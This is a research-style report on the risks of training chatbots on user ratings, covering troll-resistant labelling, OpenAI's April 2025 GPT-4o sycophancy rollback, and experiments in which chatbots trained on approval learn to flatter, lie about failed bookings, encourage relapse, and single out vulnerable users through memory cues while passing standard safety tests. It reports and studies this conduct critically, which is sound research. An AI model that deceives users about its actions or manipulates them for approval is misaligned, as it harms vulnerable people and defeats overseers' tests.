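A checking model trained mostly on trolls' labels will learn to agree with the trolls. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a method that can work despite this. The method comes from automated essay marking, where developers have to allow for rater effects, the tendency of some examiners to mark more harshly than others.

The method never looks at what a message says. Several users label the same messages, and a statistical procedure called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups. At the same time, it estimates how likely each user is to call a message from either group safe. In a simplified version, in which user $j$ labels a share $a_j$ of both kinds of message correctly, the odds that a message is unsafe are

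$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_j v_j\,\log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

Here $\pi$ is the overall share of unsafe messages, and $v_j$ is $+1$ if user $j$ chose "unsafe" and $-1$ if they chose "safe". A helper who is right 95% of the time has a weight of about 2.9. A troll who gives the wrong label 95% of the time has a weight of about −2.9, so their vote counts just as much in the opposite direction. A troll who picks labels at random 95% of the time is right 52.5% of the time, so their weight is only 0.1.

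Suppose one such helper calls a message safe and four consistent trolls call it unsafe. A majority vote would wrongly label the message unsafe. The formula reverses the trolls' votes, so all five votes count as evidence that the message is safe. If the trolls choose at random instead, their votes add almost nothing and the helper's vote decides the label.

Ilagan tested this with 50 simulated users, five of whom labelled each message. When 90% of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the same proportion of trolls answered at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote. With 45 trolls among 50 users, about 58% of messages have no helper among their five raters. For those messages, the method can still infer the correct label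 by reversing consistently wrong answers, but random answers provide no information about it.

The labels show two groups of users who contradict each other, but not which group is honest. Ilagan decides between them by assuming that most of the chatbot's messages are safe. The developer therefore has to trust the chatbot rather than most of the users. If the chatbot behaves badly enough, or a small batch happens to contain mostly offensive messages, the method will mistake the trolls for helpers and reverse the honest labels.

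The method would also have been hard to use on BlenderBot 3's website, where users rated replies in their own conversations. Several strangers would have to read the same exchange, which raises privacy problems. In Ilagan's experiments, each person labelled about 20 messages. Trolls who knew how the method worked could do more harm by answering at random. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with those of Ju and colleagues.

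### Honest users whose approval misleads

Screening is meant to catch careless or malicious users. It can't correct for sincere users who like a bad answer, and it may give them more influence. Suppose 80% of users give a thumbs-up to a reply that cheerfully tells someone to put all their savings into a friend's company. A checking model trained on these ratings will predict a thumbs-up. A careful user who gives a thumbs-down will disagree with the prediction and, after several similar ratings, may look like a troll. Removing that user would then delete the ratings that could have corrected the mistake.

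Latent class analysis would not help here, because the users who like the reply would form the larger consistent group, and the assumption that most of the chatbot's replies are good would also favour their judgement. Paying several people to rate each reply would not necessarily help either, because they might like it for the same reason the users do.

Honest disagreement seems to have been common in BlenderBot's data. Crowdworkers rated about 10% of the replies that users had liked as bad. In the trial before the launch, they rejected 30% of the likes, though under a stricter rule that rejected a like if any one of three crowdworkers objected. Xu and colleagues found that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations also seemed genuine, as people who were rude to the chatbot often rated its replies fairly. This may partly explain why removing suspicious users improved the reward model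 so little.

A like was also weak evidence of quality. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the liked replies to be good, but also 82% of the replies that no user had rated. Dislikes were more informative, since crowdworkers judged only 38% of the replies that users called off topic to be good. A developer could therefore learn more from dislikes than from likes, but only about faults that users can notice. An expert would still need to check the answers for bad advice about savings.

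## ChatGPT, April 2025: rewarding answers that users rated well

Few people relied on advice from BlenderBot 3, a research demonstration, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o, in April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. As far as anyone knows, there was no campaign of false ratings, and users had pressed thumbs-up on answers they liked.

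### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started almost at once. When one user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees). Another user had chosen to save a toaster instead of three cows and two cats in a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway tram. ChatGPT replied that this was not wrong, "just revealing" (Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*).

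OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Staff watched user feedback and other early signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to avoid new faults. The update had been available to everyone for about three days.

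The rollback removed the flattery that users were mocking but left a milder form in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which dated from late March and was known inside the company as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman conceded at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, but going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before the April update existed, Altman and other leaders had received a run of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

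The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Few of the cases can be due to a version that was live for only a few days, and a collection of cases can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. When the investigation appeared in November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

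### How an extra reward can change the winner

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer explanation, posted on 2 May, described several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One was the additional reward from thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not say in the post what the primary signal measured.

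A reward can lose its influence without anyone changing it. Suppose the total reward for a reply $y$ is

$$R(y)=m(y)+0.5\,u(y)+0.5\,v(y)$$

where $m$ is the main reward, $u$ is a new reward from thumbs ratings, and $v$ stands for some other change that happens to favour warm replies. Take the cautious and cheering replies to the person who wants to put all their savings into a friend's company. The main reward gives them 7 and 5, the thumbs reward 5 and 8, and the other change 4 and 6. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The last column uses the reward formula from the start of the report, with $\beta=0.5$ and a model that begins by giving each reply half the time.

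| Rewards in use | Cautious | Cheering | How often the trained model cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 7 | 5 | 2% |
| Main and thumbs | 9.5 | 9 | 27% |
| Main and other change | 9 | 8 | 12% |
| All three | 11.5 | 12 | 73% |

The main reward gives the cautious reply two more points than the cheering reply in every row. With either addition alone, the cautious reply still has the higher total, but with both, the cheering reply does. This is how changes that "had looked beneficial individually", as OpenAI put it, could combine to do harm. The last column shows that a developer could have had some warning. The first three rows would pass a test that checked only which reply was more common, but a test that measured how often the model cheered would show a large rise as soon as the thumbs reward was added.

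OpenAI's staff seem to have been more certain about the cause in private than in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Publicly, the company called its explanation an early assessment and said each change may have played a part. Neither of its posts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI mentioned cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

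The new reward can't explain all of the sycophancy, because GG was sycophantic before the April update introduced the reward. The two posts also give different impressions of how new it was to train on ratings. The earlier post describes thumbs ratings as a signal that OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the later one calls the reward an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps earlier versions had learned from ratings less directly, which would help to explain GG, but OpenAI has not said so.

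### Why the checks did not stop the release

Users' approval affected the update a second time, after training. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The share of users who returned each day or week was by then an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Choosing the version that users like best will tend to favour whichever one flatters most, even if training never rewarded flattery directly.

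OpenAI's offline tests could have corrected for this, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users trying to do direct harm. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse because the risk was already known. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

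Accounts differ on how clearly the company's testers warned it. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers worried about the change in tone and others said the model "felt" slightly off. The New York Times reported a more specific warning from a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed this outside the formal testing, but OpenAI's account would then omit the most useful part of the warning.

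OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. But a company can't cancel every release that makes a few people uneasy, and measurements are usually a better guide than hunches. OpenAI could have measured whether the testers' hunch was right. If the old version flattered users on 10% of a set of test questions and the new one on 15%, asking each version about 680 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. This would have been little extra work, since OpenAI already ran large sets of tests on every candidate.

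Users in the A/B test liked HH, but the public ridiculed it. OpenAI's explanation was that it had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery probably does become tiresome, but the A/B test also counted how many users came back each day, and that number went up. More likely, most people did like HH, and the complaints came from a vocal minority who recognised the flattery and posted the silliest examples. If so, OpenAI found out about the problem because HH's flattery was so obvious, as GG had attracted much less ridicule.

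### Flattering advice and the people who take it

Researchers already knew that approval could favour false answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 Anthropic study with Mrinank Sharma as lead author, examined models trained to predict human preferences. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, these models often rated a convincingly written answer that confirmed a common misconception above an accurate one that contradicted the user. Personal advice is harder for a developer to check than a factual answer of that kind. OpenAI admitted after the rollback that it had not made such advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

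Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about conflicts between people. They first found that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

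The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. A model that answered at random would also side with the writer half the time, so the result shows sycophancy only if the models are much less likely to blame people whom the community had cleared. The comparison with human advice is better evidence, though it excludes replies that didn't clearly endorse or reject the user's action, leaving 885 of 3,027 questions for the typical model.

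The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, with 1,605 participants in total, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed either to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

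| Change with the flattering reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering chatbot again. Many called it objective or fair.

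Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, and a warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but it didn't significantly change either of those results. The reply's verdict had more effect than its tone, so a developer who responds to complaints about flattery by making a chatbot sound drier may remove what annoys people and leave the bad advice.

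The experiments compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always condemned, and included no neutral version. The critical replies may have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves. The researchers say they tried neutral replies and found that readers often took them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but they involve no real relationship. All three experiments measured intentions, and only among people in the United States.

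In the live chats, the preference for flattery was about half a point (0.46) on a seven-point scale. Training can turn a preference of this size into a large change in behaviour. If a developer used these ratings directly as the reward, with $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of the flattering reply over the critical one by about a hundred.

### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments on flattery have to tell a chatbot to flatter people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for harmful exchanges that had happened without any such instruction. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and was studying its own product.

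They call an exchange disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really theirs, or with actions that go against their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. For example, Claude might agree that a user's neighbours are spying on them, call a partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or write a whole break-up message for the user to send. An automatic classifier rated this potential in each conversation, from none to severe. According to Anthropic, the potential for distorted beliefs was severe in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000.

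The researchers ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so it does not arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. It could still arise because these conversations are longer or warmer. Nobody can tell from these data how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

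Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, with one saying "it wasn't me". These low ratings are weak evidence that people mark an answer down once they see its results, because the researchers identified many of these cases from regret expressed in the conversation itself, which almost guaranteed a low rating. They would have missed a user who regretted the message a week later and never told Claude.

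People who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it kept rating their conversations above average. Most of them still held the belief. Asking them for a rating a month later would not help, because they would presumably still be grateful.

Anthropic also tested whether its training would correct for this. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that could lead a model to give a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that most often produced such replies in a trial, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best answer from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among the picked answers hardly changed as the samples grew, which suggests that the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

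That result is mildly reassuring, since the reward model did not give higher scores to the replies users preferred. It also suggests why adding a thumbs reward is risky. When the main reward is the same for two replies, even a very small weight on users' ratings will determine which one scores higher overall.

### What a thumbs-down is good for

Ratings are still useful. Even in its apology, OpenAI defended them on the grounds that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". In the BlenderBot data, too, dislikes revealed much more about the quality of a reply than likes did. Users also know things that no grader can see, such as whether the code ran on their computer or whether the answer addressed what they meant to ask.

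A thumbs-down is better evidence of a bad reply on some subjects than on others. Suppose a tenth of replies are bad. On coding questions, users might press thumbs-down for 30% of the bad replies and 1% of the good ones, so 77% of thumbs-downs would mark a real fault. On personal advice, bad replies are often flattering and good ones are sometimes unwelcome, so users might press it for 2% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. Then only 4% of thumbs-downs would mark a real fault, and a model trained to avoid them would become worse. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a developer should trust ratings more where users can see the fault, and give them little or no weight as a reward for personal advice.

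Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how ratings can also help a developer find conversations worth studying. In a sample of chats from March and April 2026, an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of those where people asked what they should do in their own lives, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user argued with it (18% against 9%).

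Anthropic used these patterns of argument to invent scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude judged how well each reply followed the company's written standard, its constitution. The reward was therefore based on the constitution, and users' approval did not directly affect it.

Anthropic then tested its new model on real conversations that users had shared by pressing a thumbs button. It chose conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. The test is demanding because models tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far, as Grok did in hostile threads. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training contributed, because much else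 had changed between the two models. Claude also did the grading, and it may share some blind spots with the model it graded.

### Sycophancy tests that can block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those of personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good, which would have reversed the decision to launch HH. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

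OpenAI said in its first post that it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. The change should reduce flattery that people grow tired of and advice they come to regret. It would do little for the Claude users who kept their false beliefs and stayed satisfied. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, and that research suggested developers would need to make more substantial changes to how they build and train models.

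A test that can block a launch needs a fixed limit on sycophancy as well as a comparison with the version in use. If each update may be, say, 10% more sycophantic than the last, five updates could raise the rate by 61%, and GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. A comparison with GG would also have made GG's own level of flattery the standard.

Measured sycophancy fell with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI claimed in the model's system card, the safety report released with it, that it had made significant advances in minimising sycophancy. On Wizwand's public leaderboard, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower is better, GPT-4o scores 14.5, the standard version of GPT-5 scores 5.2 and the reasoning version scores 4. In October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that an update had led to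 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations with distressed users.

Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company under pressure to gain users has a reason to weaken its own test, or to interpret a borderline result in its own favor. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy and suggest that regulators require audits for it before release.

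More recent reports give sycophancy less prominence. None of the seven main safety points at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions it. The card does include a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, on which Astra did better than its predecessor. OpenAI built that test from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI researchers have also tried to predict such rates by simulating a model's release in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examined kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. In 8 of 11 cases, the simulation came closer to the new rate than an estimate based on the previous model did. The method is meant to catch changes like the sudden rise in flattery in April 2025, provided that flattery is one of the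 behaviours it counts.

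## Simulated users: what a model learns when approval is the whole goal

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined users' ratings with several other rewards, so outsiders can't tell what the ratings alone would have taught ChatGPT. An earlier experiment came close to isolating the effect of approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots almost entirely on approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and praise dictators. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, a chatbot learned to pick out those users and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice.

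### How the experiment worked

Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. At the start, its safety training kept its behaviour acceptable in nearly every conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so no situation was repeated and the chatbot could not raise its ratings by memorising answers.

Another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini did this instead. The rater's instructions described what the user wanted. In conversations about overspending, some users wanted the chatbot "to affirm their decision to overspend", while others wanted it to talk them out of it. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable", or vulnerable, if harmful replies can win their approval.

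In a typical run, the chatbot held 160 conversations in each round of training. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the ten worst-rated as if users had given them a thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the chatbot's replies in the good conversations more likely and those in the bad ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, and users seldom compare two replies to the same message. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising. The reward consisted only of the rating and a small penalty for long replies.

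The researchers first tried a simpler method, which fine-tuned the chatbot on its best-rated conversations and ignored the worst. It produced similar behaviour more slowly and less reliably, so the results probably aren't specific to KTO.

### Four settings and what the chatbot learned in each

In the therapy setting, each user discussed one of 12 problems, such as gambling, theft or violence, with a chatbot therapist. One user, a chef recovering from heroin addiction, was expecting a food critic that evening and wondered about taking a small dose. The trained chatbot called this a great idea. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem planned to take medication from work and sell it, the chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

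In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip, or asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong. Its standing instructions forbade inventing ticket information, but they also gave a strong hint that concealment would work, by stating that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

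In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time. One had received an organ transplant and was thinking of skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents rejection. The chatbot suggested taking a little break. The simulation gave users who took the harmful step a good experience, which could raise their rating of the next reply. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and users took the harmful step much more often.

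In the political setting, the chatbot inferred a user's ideology from the wording of a question and learned to agree with it. When a user asked whether change sometimes requires violence, it praised Stalin for crushing his opponents.

The table shows the average rating in each setting when every user was vulnerable.

| Setting | Behaviour that training strengthened | Rating before | Rating after |
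|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouraging harmful habits | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Hiding the failed booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | Playing down risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agreeing with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In the advice setting, ratings rose by little more than a point while what users did changed greatly, which is a reason not to judge harm by the size of the rise in ratings.

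Some of the behaviour carried over to settings in which the chatbot had not been trained. The chatbot trained on risky advice consistently lied about bookings and received a rating of 7.68 for it. Political users rated the chatbot trained in therapy 9.56, almost as high as the one trained on politics. But training on bookings lowered the rating from vulnerable therapy users from the untrained model's 4.30 to 3.87.

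### The incentive to influence whoever supplies the reward

A rating depends on both the reply and the user, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by helping the user more or by changing what the user believes, feels or notices. Training reinforces whichever raises the rating. In a talk about the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll said a system trained this way has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary".

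User feedback has the familiar problems of flattery, hasty ratings and trolls. Williams and colleagues add that users can't see everything the chatbot did, such as a failed booking. Paid raters share several of these weaknesses, but a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals a great deal about themselves during the conversation, which the chatbot could use to tailor its tricks to them.

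The chatbot influenced users to different degrees in the four settings. The vulnerable therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, and the chatbot merely learned to supply it. Their profiles described them as gullible, but Williams and colleagues point out that they did not rate gullibly, since they gave high marks only to replies that endorsed the harmful plan. This is extreme sycophancy, and calling it manipulation stretches the word somewhat. The lies about bookings and the advice that pushed undecided users towards harm are clearer cases of manipulation, because the chatbot earned its rating by changing what people believed or did.

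### Why targeting 2% of users pays

It seems unlikely that every therapy user would want encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues mixed the two types of user and lowered the share of vulnerable users to 2%. The chatbot can give different people different replies, so the preferences of the other 98% need not stop it from encouraging vulnerable users to relapse.

Suppose an honest reply earns 7 from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 10 from the vulnerable 2% and 2 from the rest. The average ratings for three strategies are then

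$$\begin{aligned}
\text{manipulate everyone:}\quad & 0.02\times 10+0.98\times 2=2.16\\
\text{be honest with everyone:}\quad & 0.02\times 7+0.98\times 7=7.00\\
\text{manipulate only the vulnerable:}\quad & 0.02\times 10+0.98\times 7=7.06
\end{aligned}$$

Targeting scores 0.06 points higher. It would still score higher if only one user in a million were vulnerable, provided the chatbot could identify that person, but the gain might be too small for the chatbot to learn targeting in training.

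The measured ratings follow the same pattern. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment, and the last combines them for a population in which 2% of users are vulnerable.

| Chatbot | Vulnerable users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on vulnerable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

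A developer watching the average rating would see a modest improvement of 0.39 points. Only about a ninth of that improvement comes from the vulnerable users. The rest comes from people who wanted good advice and rated the new chatbot slightly higher. The chatbot could seem better to almost everybody while encouraging a few people to harm themselves.

The average gain was only 0.06, but the training method magnified it by learning from the conversations with the most extreme ratings. If three of 160 users are vulnerable and the chatbot manipulates all three, their ratings of 10 put their conversations among the ten best, which become the positive examples. About 2% of users then supply 30% of those examples. Real thumbs-up buttons might magnify the gain less, because a user who would give a 7 can press the same button as one who would give a 10.

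### How the chatbot recognised them

In the 2% experiment, each conversation began with notes about the user, similar to the memory that commercial chatbots keep. Vulnerable users had traits such as overreliance on the therapist, and others had traits such as independence. The researchers gave one trained chatbot the same message from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, and changed only the traits in the notes. When his traits included openness to feedback, the chatbot helped him look for the causes of his anger. When they included a belief that the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to shout more often.

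The cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers removed the traits about gullibility and made vulnerable users like red and the others like blue. The chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original traits. It could also use differences in how users described their problem or answered its first reply. With these subtler cues it made more mistakes, and about 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

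Targeting raises the average rating only if the cue is reliable enough. With the invented ratings above, manipulating someone raises the expected rating only if the chance that they are vulnerable exceeds 62.5%. When half of all users are vulnerable, a weak cue can be enough. When 2% are, the cue has to be very strong, because wrongly manipulating just over 1% of the other users would cancel the gain. A chatbot that manipulates 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others would average 7.63 in the evenly mixed population, but only 6.07 in the one with 2%, well below the 7 it would get by being honest.

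The 2% result therefore relies on notes that nearly reveal the answer. Real memories may sometimes be that revealing, for example when a user has told a chatbot for months that they trust it more than their doctor. A developer could make targeting harder by removing such details from the model's input, but the colour test shows that removing the obvious traits may not be enough.

### Standard tests that missed the behaviour

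Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained chatbots, and on all three a higher score is worse. The first measures how far a hint from the user shifts the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the chatbot praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the chatbot completes each of a set of sentences 25 times, and the score is how often at least one of the 25 completions is toxic.

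| Chatbot | Swayed by hints | Biased praise | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. This is unsurprising, since a quiz question contains no sign that the user is vulnerable. In an earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Ordinary personalisation created this one, although attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose.

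Another language model that read conversations like those used in training could recognise the open encouragement in the therapy and political settings, but it was less reliable with subtle nudges. This kind of check also needs the developer's own data, because outsiders don't know which users or cues to include. If 2% of users trigger the behaviour, a random sample of 150 real conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those users. Even a million quiz questions would miss the behaviour if none contained the cue. Sending the same message from users with different profiles, as the researchers did with the restaurant owner, is a more efficient test, but the tester has to guess which profile detail matters.

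### What the written reasoning contained

The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. It had trained without a scratchpad, with users of whom 10% were vulnerable, so the training had never rewarded the reasoning itself.

In its scratchpad, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It planned to tell an exhausted man trying to stay off methamphetamine that he needed the drug for his job, and to leave out its dangers, but when only the user's traits were different, it planned to warn him about relapsing. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. In a few scratchpads, the model didn't appeal to the user's welfare and wrote that it aimed to exploit his vulnerabilities.

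Reasoning in its scratchpad hardly ever led the chatbot to change course. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot advised against it in one of 20 replies, the only time in the analysis that the researchers saw the scratchpad prevent harmful advice. Yet when they asked the same chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no, so questioning a model about its principles would not have exposed the problem.

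These examples don't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. Its instructions told it to keep asking why it wanted each goal, which may have produced some of the more sinister motives. Written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produces a reply. A developer could still treat the reasoning as a warning sign, since a plan to hide dangers from a user deserves investigation whether or not it caused the reply.

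### Adding safety data

One attempted remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections of human judgements about which replies are more helpful or less harmful, one of them from Anthropic. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting.

The remedy did improve the test scores. In the last row of the table above, the chatbot looks much safer than the original model, although it still encouraged vulnerable users to do dangerous things. A developer who relied on those tests would conclude that the remedy had worked. The mismatch probably arose because the safety examples were more like the test questions than like conversations with vulnerable users, so the chatbot could learn to behave well on the tests while still behaving badly in those conversations.

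### Letting another model veto bad examples

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. Williams and colleagues tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the strict scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

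In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning the error. Users would eventually discover a false reservation, but someone who decides not to go may never learn that the chatbot steered them away. The veto model could see the error message, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

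For example, suppose 100 replies include ten lies rated 9, ten discouraging nudges rated 7 and 80 honest admissions of the error rated 3. Without a filter, the highest-rated sixteenth is all lies. If a filter removes every lie and two of the nudges, 88 replies remain and the highest-rated sixteenth is all nudges. The honest replies never become positive examples, because the chatbot still copies the remaining replies that users rate highest.

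In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples, yet the chatbot still became harmful. It apparently learned from borderline replies that the veto did not remove. After this training, it told a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job.

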